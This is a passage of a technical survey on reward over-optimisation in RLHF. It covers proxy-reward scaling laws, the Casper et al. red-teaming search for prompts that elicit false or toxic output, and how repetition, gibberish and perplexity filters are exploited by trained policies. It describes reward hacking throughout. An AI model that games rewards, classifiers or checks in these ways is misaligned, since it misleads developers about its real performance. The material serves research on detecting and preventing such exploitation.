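The constant a describes the early gain and b the later damage. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles both how far a search can safely go and the most it can gain. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

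Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000. They also showed that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the decline in the gold score. With such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would raise the gold score by less and less per unit of KL divergence, but would never lower it. The proxy's errors must therefore get worse as the search moves further from the initial policy. The method is limited because the gold model is itself a learned reward model, so a bad output that both models score highly counts as a success.

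Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some over-optimisation remained.

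The role of data was the least tidy part of the 2022 results, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for it. Let Δ be the average gain in gold reward, σ the standard deviation of gold rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that, in a simplified model,

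Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a KL divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K draws. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so they can't guide a choice among more than that. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons provide no information to guide further optimisation.

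In the most generous case, p = 1, the useful KL divergence with 300,000 comparisons ends at about 13.3 nats, and the gain can't exceed 5.2σ. A hundred times as much data would raise these limits only to 17.9 nats and 6.0σ. The same calculation gives a limit of about 12 nats for 64,832 comparisons, far below the 250 nats of the "pls halp" policy. Comparing 12 with 250 is rough, because reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than ideal selection does for the same gain.

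Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Growth with the square root of log M fitted the results well (R² of 97% to 99%), and better than growth with M or its square root. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, which makes them useful on new text but also leads to confident mistakes on gibberish. The formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn downwards, so it is better read as a limit on what the data can support than as a prediction of how far performance falls beyond that limit.

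Researchers still disagree about how much the KL penalty itself helps. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold score at the same KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early, and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement-learning runs. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

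Newer comparisons mostly report results at the end of training, so they don't settle that question. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned several methods separately for each model size. Training with no restraint usually gave only a modest improvement over the starting policy, and a KL penalty did better. Gradient regularisation, a penalty on the size of the training gradient, did best overall, especially with weak reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also reports that the KL penalty significantly reduces reward hacking, but argues that it restricts what the policy can learn.

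*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a bad reward can move the policy but doesn't improve the reward. It also cites recent large training runs that succeeded without an explicit KL penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which leave less room for gibberish than a learned score does. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) is closer to the learned-score case. It trained translation models without the penalty and measured quality with COMETKiwi, a learned metric. Quality still improved substantially, mostly in the first 400 steps, while the responses, which included the model's reasoning, tended to grow longer as training continued.

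## A search for false statements that found text neither true nor false

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to write prompts. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which the training did not change, continued each prompt, and a classifier scored the continuation. In the text experiments described so far, the classifier scored the policy's own text. The purpose here was red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail so that developers can find its failures before release. The researchers were looking for prompts that made GPT-3 produce obviously false statements.

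The goal was to find a prompt that makes GPT-3 produce a false statement. A prompt is an exploit if the classifier labels its continuation false even though it isn't a false statement. Gibberish, for example, can't be false because it makes no claim. GPT-3 is long out of date, but this difficulty doesn't depend on how capable it was.

### How the search worked

In "explore", the first of the three steps named in the paper's title, Casper and colleagues collected 80,000 sentences from GPT-3. Without a prompt, GPT-3 rarely wrote anything objectively true or false, so they prompted it with phrases such as "A weird fact:". They discarded sentences that contained pronouns or did not end in a full stop, as well as the 15% that least resembled factual claims. They then grouped the sentences by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and sampled across the groups to get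 20,000 varied sentences.

In the "establish" step they obtained labels and trained five classifiers on them. In the "exploit" step they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2-large, the same size of model that Ziegler and colleagues had used, to write prompts. The reward combined the classifiers' confidence that GPT-3's continuation was false with a term that favoured prompts that differed from one another. They added the second term to prevent mode collapse, which had occurred in earlier prompt generators.

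The code that Casper and colleagues released gives the exact formula for a companion experiment, a search for prompts that make the smaller model GPT-2-xl write toxic text. The reward for a prompt was

R = 0.5·s − 5·m.

Here s is the average of the five classifiers' logits for the label "toxic", where a logit is the raw number a classifier computes for a label before converting it into a probability. The classifiers score only the continuation. To get m, the code computes the distance d between the embedding of this prompt and that of each prompt scored with it, then averages e^(−d/100). It also limits R to between −5 and 5 and sets R to −5 for any prompt of ten characters or fewer.

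If all the prompts are identical, every distance is 0, m equals 1 and each prompt loses 5 points. Prompts that are far apart lose almost nothing. A policy that repeats one prompt would need a logit 10 points higher to make up the difference.

Neither term measures whether the text makes sense. The code includes a KL penalty, but it keeps only the prompts close to what GPT-2-large would write. The continuations come from an unchanged model, which can still write strange text after a strange prompt.

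### Three sets of labels

Casper and colleagues repeated the search for false statements with three sets of labels. The first came from *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote about things with a Wikipedia entry, such as Harry Potter or penguins. The training portion has 5,088 claims of each kind. While checking the evaluation portion, Onoe and colleagues removed about 18% of the claims, mostly because they were subjective, ambiguous or not factual. Removing them made sense for a test of factual knowledge, but as training data for a reward, CREAK has only two labels and few examples of text that neither label fits.

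For the second set, two paid contractors labelled each of the 20,000 GPT-3 sentences. They judged whether a typical adult would call the sentence "true", "false" or "neither". "Neither" covered opinions, vague statements, statements without context, facts that few people know, and ungrammatical fragments. A sentence also counted as "neither" if one contractor chose "true" and the other "false". In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, 60% of the sentences are labelled "true", 22% "false" and 18% "neither". For the third set, ChatGPT labelled the same sentences with the same three options.

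The search ran twice with each set of labels. The table gives averages.

| Source of labels | Options | Validation accuracy on false statements | GPT-3's original sentences classified as false | Continuations classified as false after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | true, false | 75% | 61% | 95% |
| People (CommonClaim) | true, false, neither | 44% | 30% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | true, false, neither | 63% | 17% | 76% |

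All three searches raised the score, but they found different kinds of text. With CREAK, one run produced strings of insults and obscenities, and the other produced garbled reports of violent crimes, mostly against pregnant women. With ChatGPT's labels, one run produced text about sexual violence, and the other produced nonsense with programming vocabulary, such as "ipadsdress and no dog autoselct in datalist apprence view". Casper and colleagues saw no apparent tendency towards dishonesty in any of these four runs.

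With the human labels, the prompts were mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. The continuations were often disfluent but sometimes contained political misinformation. This was the only set of labels that Casper and colleagues considered successful.

Validation accuracy would have ranked the three sets the wrong way round, because the CREAK classifiers were the most accurate on false statements and the human-label classifiers were the least accurate. The increase in score would also have misled a developer, because it was largest with ChatGPT's labels.

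One reason is that the accuracy figures are not comparable. A random guess is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three, and each classifier was tested on its own kind of data. The 75% for CREAK is for claims that crowdworkers wrote. On GPT-3's original sentences, the CREAK classifiers labelled 61% "false", while people labelled 22% "false" and 18% "neither". Even if every "neither" sentence was really false, people had called at least a third of the sentences that the CREAK classifiers labelled "false" true. The classifiers were therefore unreliable on GPT-3's text before any optimisation, and a developer could have found this by comparing their labels with a small human-labelled sample.

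Casper and colleagues argue that a classifier's accuracy matters less than whether the classifier provides a suitable reward signal, but they don't explain how to recognise a suitable signal before training. Their results fit this argument, but don't imply that a less accurate classifier makes a better reward.

The search for toxic text had some success, although its classifiers were barely more accurate than the CREAK classifiers. In validation, they recognised 76% of toxic sentences, while the CREAK classifiers recognised 75% of false statements. A separate toxicity classifier labelled fewer than 1% of GPT-2-xl's original sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of the continuations after training. This check was not fully independent, because the separate classifier had also supplied the training labels. The threshold for counting a text as toxic was also low, at a probability of 0.1.

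Two differences might explain why the search for toxic text went better. The toxicity classifiers were trained on sentences written by the model under attack, whereas the CREAK classifiers were not. Also, a string of insults is toxic even if it is incoherent, while text has to make a coherent claim to be false.

### Whether the political claims were false

The judgement that four of the runs found no falsehoods is based on reading samples. Casper and colleagues did not have people label the continuations, and they did not measure the correlation between the classifier's score and actual falsehood. "No apparent tendency" is therefore a weaker finding than "uncorrelated", which has a precise statistical meaning.

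In one cross-check, the classifiers trained on human labels did not classify the printed examples from the other two searches as false. This is useful because those classifiers had played no part in the reward. They recognised only 44% of false statements in validation. Even so, if all ten printed CREAK continuations had been false and the classifiers' errors were independent, the chance of missing all ten would have been 0.56^10, or about 0.3%. The real chance is higher, because continuations from the same run are similar and the classifiers probably make the same mistake on several of them.

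Nobody fact-checked the output of the human-label search, so the evidence that it found falsehoods is weaker than the contrast between the searches suggests. Casper and colleagues searched the training sentences labelled false for political statements and found none about Republicans or Congress, one each about Democrats and Obama, and one about Russia and politics. They concluded that the classifiers had generalised, and had learned to recognise frequent disinformation in a subject that the training data barely covered.

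But the same gap in the data would also be expected if the high scores were mistakes, like those in Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment on missing coverage. The printed examples give some support to this second explanation. The classifiers saw the continuations without their prompts, and at least six of the ten are fragments when read that way. One is a phrase about the "60-day review process" for a Supreme Court nominee that breaks off before any verb. Under the instructions given to the contractors, such a fragment counts as "neither". Other examples do contain a claim of sorts, including "nominees in 2016 and 2020 typically purchase steroids have tonsil".

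Casper and colleagues' results support the claim that human labels steered the search to a subject in which falsehoods are common, but not the claim that the score distinguished false political statements from true ones. A direct test of the second claim would compare the classifiers' scores for true and false political statements written in the same broken style, but the paper reports no such test.

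### What the "neither" label could and could not do

When a classifier has only two labels, the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to 1. Any text that looks unlike a true claim must therefore get a high probability of being false, even if it makes no claim. With a third label, the classifier can give gibberish a low probability for both "true" and "false".

Research on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text, supports the idea for ordinary statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 models with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled these true or false, even though they had a procedure for abstaining. Probes trained with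 a third class did substantially better. However, they learned that class from other statements about invented things, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test whether it holds up against text designed to fool it.

The results for classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels suggest that adding a third label, "neither", is not enough to prevent such text. These classifiers correctly labelled 58% of the "neither" sentences in validation. The classifiers trained on human labels got only 19% right, which is worse than guessing among three labels. But the search against the ChatGPT-label classifiers still produced nonsense and violent text, much like the search against CREAK. The third label therefore can't by itself explain why the human labels gave better results.

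Comparing the human labels with ChatGPT's is more informative than comparing either with CREAK, because the sentences and label options were the same and only the labeller changed. CREAK differed from CommonClaim in its authors, size, number of labels and standard of truth. ChatGPT and the contractors agreed on 54% of the sentences, compared with about 39% expected by chance from how often each used each label. The contractors labelled as false only about 43% of the sentences that ChatGPT labelled false. Casper and colleagues suspect that biased labels made this reward easier to exploit, though they describe the cause as unclear. Some of the difference could also be luck, since there were only two runs per set of labels.

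The way they prepared the sentences may also have weakened the "neither" label. Contractors were told to label fragments "neither", but the explore step had already removed sentences without a full stop and those that least resembled factual claims. Most of the remaining "neither" examples were complete sentences, such as "Rainforests are amazing places." The classifiers therefore had little chance to learn that broken text belongs under that label. The "fooling" class that Nguyen and colleagues added for images had a similar limit.

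The reward formula could have caused a further problem. The toxicity code uses the raw logit of the target label as the reward and ignores the other logits. If the search for false statements used the same formula with three labels, a high "neither" logit would not have reduced the reward. Suppose a classifier gives a text the logits 0 for "true", 6 for "false" and 0 for "neither", so that the probability of "false" is 99.5%. Raising the "neither" logit to 8 lowers that probability to 12% but leaves the reward unchanged. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward would avoid this, but it would not have changed the result for most of the final continuations, because the classifiers labeled about three-quarters of them false.

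### Five classifiers with shared mistakes

Averaging five classifiers should make a reward harder to exploit if the classifiers make different mistakes. The five in the code from Casper and colleagues probably make similar ones, because they start from the same pretrained model, learn from the same saved set of sentences and paraphrases, and differ only in their random seed.

Suppose each classifier's error has variance σ², and a fraction ρ of that variance is common to all five. The variance of their average error is then ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/5. Averaging cuts the typical error by 55% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only about 8% if ρ is 0.8. The value 0.8 is invented, but a search for high scores will favour shared errors because averaging doesn't reduce them.

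Ensembles also gave partial protection in experiments with other rewards. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several exploits still worked against them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that learned to solve mathematics word problems with other models' judgements as its reward. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward continued to rise, as had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently found wrong answers that the ensemble scored highly.

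### Runs without the diversity term

Casper and colleagues also removed the diversity term to see what it contributed. In the toxicity experiment, the prompts then consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and GPT-2-xl continued them in the same way. None of the continuations counted as toxic. There is no sign that the repetition earned a high reward, so this was collapse and not an exploit, although it looks like the repetitive text in earlier cases.

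In the search for false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical: "Donald Trump Donald Donald Donald John TrumpHouse Republican threatens". This is clear evidence of mode collapse. GPT-3's continuations still varied because its words were sampled at random from its predictions. Casper and colleagues do not report what share of these continuations the classifiers labelled false, so it is unclear whether the repeated prompt also exploited the classifiers.

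The toxicity search succeeded to some extent with the diversity term, so the term did more than make the prompts look varied. It did not remove mode collapse completely. In one run with human labels, four of the five printed prompts begin "Republicans are accusing" and the fifth begins "Republicans have accused". The term compares prompts only with each other, so it does not penalize repetition within a prompt. One prompt from the toxicity search reads "Considering people who tell women why people who tell women".

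The CREAK and ChatGPT searches used the diversity term throughout and still produced text that was neither true nor false. Varied prompts can lead to continuations that are varied but meaningless, and the reward had no term that directly penalised gibberish, though later work on prompt generators added one.

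## Repetition and gibberish filters inside the training reward

Many developers add a filter for repetition or gibberish to the reward, which Casper and colleagues did not. These filters check only the form of a text, so running them on every output takes little compute. They have helped keep some training runs stable, but they also make mistakes, and training can exploit those too.

### What each filter measures

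Most repetition filters count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The usual measure, Distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which concerns reward models for reasoning, subtracts this ratio from 1 for pairs and for triples, and uses the larger result as its repeat score. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026) describes a detector of forged images and text whose training reward includes the penalty

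−1.0 × (1 − distinct trigrams / total trigrams).

Other developers penalise repetition only above a threshold. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model that began repeating phrases because part of its reward depended on length. Its developers responded by penalising repeated trigrams above a threshold.

A text of N tokens has N − 2 trigrams. The table applies the OmniVL-Guard formula to four short texts, counting each word as one token.

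| Text | Trigrams | Distinct trigrams | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, twenty times | 18 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| A phrase of five different tokens, four times | 18 | 5 | 0.28 | −0.72 |
| Twenty different words in random order | 18 | 18 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The single word "Solution" | 0 | 0 | undefined | depends on the code |

Word salad gets a perfect ratio because it never repeats itself. For the answer "Solution", the formula divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to choose a value. The natural choice is no penalty, since nothing repeats, but that lets a near-empty answer pass.

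A ratio over the whole text can also hide a loop. If a 2,000-token answer ends with 200 copies of one token and has no other repeats, its ratio is still 0.90. Counting within a sliding window would catch the loop.

Compression can also measure repetition, because a compressor replaces repeated text with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives code lengths for one such compressor, LZSS. A new token takes log₂ V + 1 bits, where V is the vocabulary size, and a match of length L that starts D tokens back takes log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits. With GPT-2's vocabulary, twenty different tokens take about 332 bits. Twenty copies of one token take about 22 if matches may overlap the text they encode, so the compression ratio is 0.07. Ginart and colleagues use these lengths to adjust token probabilities while a model writes, but a developer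 could also put the ratio into a reward.

Gibberish needs other tests. A language detector can flag mixed languages, and simple rules can flag garbled characters. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. A trained gibberish detector is a classifier that learned from labelled examples of nonsense, so, like other classifiers, it is weak on text unlike its training data.

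### Why a perplexity ceiling misses loops

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)).

A text has a perplexity of 10 if a language model gives every token in it a probability of one tenth. If the model gives random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary a probability of 1/50,257 each, their perplexity is about 50,000, so almost any perplexity limit rejects them.

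Loops are different, because the model can soon predict the next token from the context. In the earlier example, a random five-token phrase repeats, and each token after the first five has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is about 10 after 24 tokens, 1.9 after 100 and 1.5 after 200. A perplexity ceiling high enough for ordinary prose will also let this loop through, by a wider margin as the loop gets longer.

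*Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) measured the effect in GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, about 38% of the four-token sequences in the model's output were repeats that had become more probable since their previous occurrence, compared with 1.7% when it sampled at random from its more probable tokens. The paper didn't test larger models.

A developer could set a floor as well as a ceiling, to also reject text that is too predictable. Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test for images works on the same principle. But a floor would also reject standard legal clauses and famous quotations, which a language model may predict almost perfectly.

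Averaging perplexity over a whole output can also hide a short run of gibberish. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes a story from a model trained on its own verification signal, in which stray symbols interrupt an otherwise readable opening sentence. If a 300-token story averages 2.5 nats per token, its perplexity is 12. Replacing six ordinary tokens with symbols at 12 nats each raises the perplexity only to about 15. A rule that flags unusual characters would work better here.

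The same paper also suggests that changing the reward can reduce repetition without a filter. The original model, Qwen3-4B, had a repetition score of 11.5. Training on rubric scores raised it to 13.6, while training with pairwise comparisons and a curriculum lowered it to 7.5.

### Discarding, replacing and subtracting

When a filter flags an output, the developer can discard the sample, replace its reward with a fixed low value, or subtract a penalty from its reward. These options affect training differently because reinforcement learning responds to differences between rewards. For example, *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) generated up to 64 responses per prompt and compared each response's reward with the average of the others.

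The table shows this comparison for four invented responses. A positive number means that training makes the response more probable. The filter flags only one response, a loop that the classifier scores at 0.9.

| Response | Classifier's score | No filter | Discard the loop | Replace its reward with −1 | Subtract 0.2 from its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.9 | +0.53 | no update | −1.37 | +0.33 |
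| Good answer | 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.63 | +0.07 |
| Fair answer | 0.4 | −0.13 | +0.05 | +0.50 | −0.07 |
| Poor answer | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.25 | +0.23 | −0.33 |

If the filter only subtracts 0.2 from the loop's score, training will still favour the loop over every honest answer. The penalty would have to exceed 0.53 to make the loop less probable. Reward models have no maximum score, so no fixed penalty is large enough for all of them. Replacing the loop's score with −1 avoids this problem because the original score no longer matters, but the −1 lowers the average so much that even the poor answer becomes more probable. Discarding the loop leaves only the honest answers to compare, but it doesn't directly teach the policy to avoid loops.

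All three methods need some acceptable responses. If every response to a prompt loops and receives −1, each reward equals the average of the others and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This may explain why Hou and colleagues found that training at a sampling temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps. They suggest that at low temperatures, a model that has started to repeat itself rarely samples a coherent response that could help it recover.

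Some developers limit how far penalties can lower the reward. In an experiment with one mathematics problem, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 for circular reasoning and 0.5 for a missing final answer, but never lets the total fall below 0. A response with a partial-credit score of 0.5 drops to 0.2 if its reasoning is circular, and to 0 if it also omits the answer. The floor keeps penalties from overwhelming the reward, but once a response is at 0, further faults do not lower its score.

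### T1 and its −1 reward

Hou and colleagues trained language models to solve mathematics problems with long chains of reasoning. They set the reward to −1 for outputs with repeated n-grams, excessive length, mixed languages or garbled characters, and otherwise left it unchanged. The table compares a 14-billion-parameter model's results on the MATH500 benchmark after training with and without this penalty.

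| Training step | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Overlong responses with penalty | Overlong responses without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78.6% | 79.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 79.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 120 | 81.2% | 76.4% | 1.6% | 16.3% |
| 160 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.7% | not reported |

The penalty made little difference at first, but without it responses quickly grew much longer after about 100 steps and accuracy fell. The comparison removes the whole penalty, so it can't separate the effect of the repetition and gibberish rules from that of the length limit. The length limit may account for much of the effect, given how many responses ran too long without it. The original reward could also be a plain check of the answer, so the result is better evidence that such penalties stabilise training than that they stop a policy from exploiting a classifier.

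During training, the policy also began to write fluent but "semantically irregular" text, and the entropy of its responses rose sharply. Hou and colleagues added further rules for low-quality text and a perplexity filter. T1 used a high sampling temperature and an entropy bonus, both of which encourage less predictable text whether or not it earns a higher reward. These settings are at least as likely to explain the changes as the policy finding a way around the first set of rules.

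### A gibberish detector in red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model to write prompts that would draw toxic responses from other models. A toxicity classifier gave each response y a score R(y) between 0 and 1. Their method also rewarded prompts that differed from earlier ones. For the experiments with instruction-following models, they wanted the prompts to look like something a person might type, so they added

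G(x) = −P(prompt x is gibberish)

to the reward. The probability came from a public detector that covers random characters, word salad and milder faults such as "Madhur study in a teacher".

The training also had a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, so a random string with a KL divergence of 260 nats would lose just 0.26 points. Text with a gibberish probability of 1 from the detector would lose a full point, which equals the maximum toxicity score. Smaller increases in gibberish could still raise the total reward, for example if a change added 0.05 to the gibberish probability and 0.1 to the toxicity score.

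Hong and colleagues report that all their methods reached G ≤ −0.1, "meaning that the majority of generated text is not gibberish". The inequality seems to be reversed. G runs from −1 to 0, so G ≤ −0.1 would mean a gibberish probability of at least 10%, while G ≥ −0.1 would mean at most 10%. They used the gibberish penalty with every reinforcement-learning method in these experiments, so comparing the methods doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

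The printed prompts are mostly readable, although against one target, Dolly-v2-7B, the policy sometimes wrote incomplete sentences. A readable prompt could still draw a harmless reply that the toxicity classifier flagged. Against LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic output, the search found 196 prompts whose responses were flagged. Hong and colleagues print four of these prompts in their main text. One asks for the most important thing a child can do for a parent. The model politely replies that the question is not coherent, and the classifier gives this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. In response to another, the model denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gives that reply a 51% probability.

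None of the four replies is toxic in any ordinary sense. The model probably wrote them because it was instructed to explain when a question made no sense. Four chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how many of the 196 were false alarms. But if they are typical, the search had found exploits of the toxicity classifier that a gibberish filter would not be expected to reject, because both prompt and reply were fluent English.

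### KnowRL's keyword and perplexity filters

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains language models to judge more consistently which tasks they can do. The model writes a task that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges the task's feasibility eight times. The reward is the share of those judgements that agree with the majority, so it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The reward uses no outside labels.

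Spot checks showed that the models had begun to write overly simple or overly complex tasks, and had picked up words that made agreement more likely. A text-only model will almost always agree with itself that it can't generate an image, for example. Kale and Dhami therefore discarded three kinds of task:

- tasks that overlapped too much with existing ones, as measured by ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score;
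- tasks with certain keywords, such as "image", "video" or "training models";
- tasks whose perplexity under the original model exceeded a fixed threshold.

After 30 rounds of training, consistency between the tasks a model generated and its later judgements of them rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper's headline gain of 28% is Llama's relative improvement, equivalent to 9.4 percentage points. On an external set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the F1 score rose by 7.0 points for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen. These comparisons are with the untrained models, so they show that the whole method helped but not how much the filters contributed.

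Overly easy tasks were part of the problem, but the filters don't measure difficulty. In round 25, Llama wrote a feasible task to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French. It contains none of the listed keywords, and its wording is too ordinary for a perplexity ceiling to catch. An infeasible task from the same round was to give the exact cause of a mass extinction, with "irrefutable evidence". Such demands could replace the banned keywords, since they also make the verdict easy to predict, but one example isn't enough to show that they did.

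Keyword filters can also discard valid requests. A rule against the word "image" would remove a request to explain how image compression works, which a text-only model can answer.

### False alarms on legitimate repetition

Code, tables and verse contain legitimate repetition. If a table has ten rows, with the same four markup tags around a different number in each, and every tag and number is one token, then 32 of its 48 trigrams are distinct. Its ratio of distinct to total trigrams is therefore 0.67. The nursery rhyme "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" has a ratio of 0.94 when sung once and 0.50 when sung twice. Word salad scores 1.0, so any threshold that rejects the rhyme sung twice will still accept word salad.

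*Linking Process to Outcome* removes code blocks and mathematical formulas before counting, which prevents some of these errors. But a policy could then repeat text inside a code block undetected, so the developer would need a separate check there. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that their compression penalty may similarly do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times. No one seems to have published measurements of how often training filters wrongly flag code, tables or verse.

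False alarms do the most harm when the developer replaces the reward with a penalty. In T1, a wrongly flagged correct answer could fall from 1 to −1, below the 0 given to a wrong answer. If the filter wrongly flagged 10% of long correct solutions, their average reward would be 0.8. Training would then favour a shorter method that was right only 85% of the time.

Penalising repetition only in bad responses can limit the harm. *VAGEN* (2025) trains agents that act on images over several turns, and a program compares their reasoning with a description of the true state. The agent loses 0.1 points only if its response is both repetitive and a poor match. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* likewise exempts responses that reach the exact answer. But this requires a reliable way to tell good responses from bad ones, and developers often use a classifier reward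 because they lack one. In the *Stop Summation* experiment, the collapse began when the answer checker marked repetitive responses as correct, so this kind of penalty would not have applied to them.

### Stacked penalties and a model that echoed its prompt

In *RLNVR* (2025), Krishnan and Evans describe what can happen when developers respond to each failure with another penalty. They trained a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) to write social media posts about news articles. The reward, usually between 0.1 and 0.8, measured how similar a post was to earlier posts that had done well.

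The posts were varied for about 80 steps, but by step 100 or so, all eight responses to a prompt had become the article's title followed by its link. Krishnan and Evans explain that identical rewards cancel out and produce no update, which the model learned to treat as safe. This explains why the policy kept producing these posts, but not why it started, since nothing in the algorithm rewards a lack of updates. Avoiding penalties, which they also mention, is a better explanation.

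Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for responses that resembled each other. The responses then began to repeat phrases internally, so they added another penalty, of 0.15 to 0.2, when more than 30% of three- and four-word phrases were repeats. As the penalties accumulated, the model began to echo its prompt, including the system prompt with its instructions for writing a post. Krishnan and Evans then reworded the system prompt and cut the penalties by 60–75%.

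The paper is inconsistent about the maximum total penalty. One passage gives −0.85 as the original maximum, while others give −2.8 as the original and −0.85 as the total after the cuts. The listed penalties add up to between −0.85 and −1.0. The second version is more plausible, because going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a cut of 70%. However, the paper recommends keeping stacked penalties below half of typical positive rewards. For rewards of up to 0.8, that limit would be 0.4, and the reduced total of 0.85 is more than twice that.

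Large penalties can weaken the original reward even for responses that don't incur them. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses earn 0.6 and four earn 0.3, and one of the weaker four incurs a penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, the normalised rewards are +0.94 for the good responses and −0.67 for the unpenalised weak ones. With a penalty of 2.8, they are +0.50 and +0.20. The gap between good and weak shrinks by a factor of about five, and most of what the policy can learn from this group is to avoid the penalty.

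Krishnan and Evans's account is a useful record of failures, but it can't establish their causes. The model was very small, and several settings changed between runs. They found that training on posts of up to 80 tokens and then generating up to 150 caused repetition by itself. In their preliminary tests on six prompts, the share of responses with significant repetition fell from 28% to 17%, but some posts still ended in repeated hashtags.

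Penalties applied while a model writes have produced similar side effects. Ginart and colleagues describe a common penalty that grows each time a token appears. In one long reasoning trace, the model repeated a token until the penalty became too high, then switched to repeating another. Zhu and colleagues note that too strong a repetition penalty can make the model stop early. A training penalty could also encourage short outputs, since a very short answer leaves little room for repetition.

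### The filter becomes a second target

Once a filter affects the reward, training pushes the policy toward outputs that score well on both the classifier and the filter. Any useless output that the classifier overrates and the filter misses earns a high reward, so optimisation selects for the filter's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

The invented film-review classifier from earlier makes this concrete. It adds 2.0 for each "wonderful" and 1.2 for each "moving", so ten copies of "wonderful" earn the maximum of 20. Suppose the developer now demands that every trigram be different. This ten-word review passes:

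"wonderful wonderful wonderful moving wonderful moving moving moving wonderful wonderful"

All eight of the string's trigrams are distinct, so its ratio is a perfect 1.0, and its score is 16.8. Even the strictest possible trigram filter lowers the policy's score by only 3.2 points, and it does not make the review more useful. A gibberish filter might reject this string, but the search would then continue among strings that pass both filters.

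Learned detectors have gaps that are harder to list in advance. Work on GenBreak, a system for red teaming image generators, reportedly found that a gibberish detector missed text that abused punctuation.

An LLM judge can also serve as the filter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques of responses and earns a reward when its critiques resemble human ones. When this reward measured the share of human points covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Under F1, which also penalises superfluous points, the model repeated identical critiques after longer training. Its similarity reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The developers then told the similarity judge to check for repeated arguments first. This addresses the repetition they had seen, but the check relies on the same kind of judgement that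 the model had exploited.

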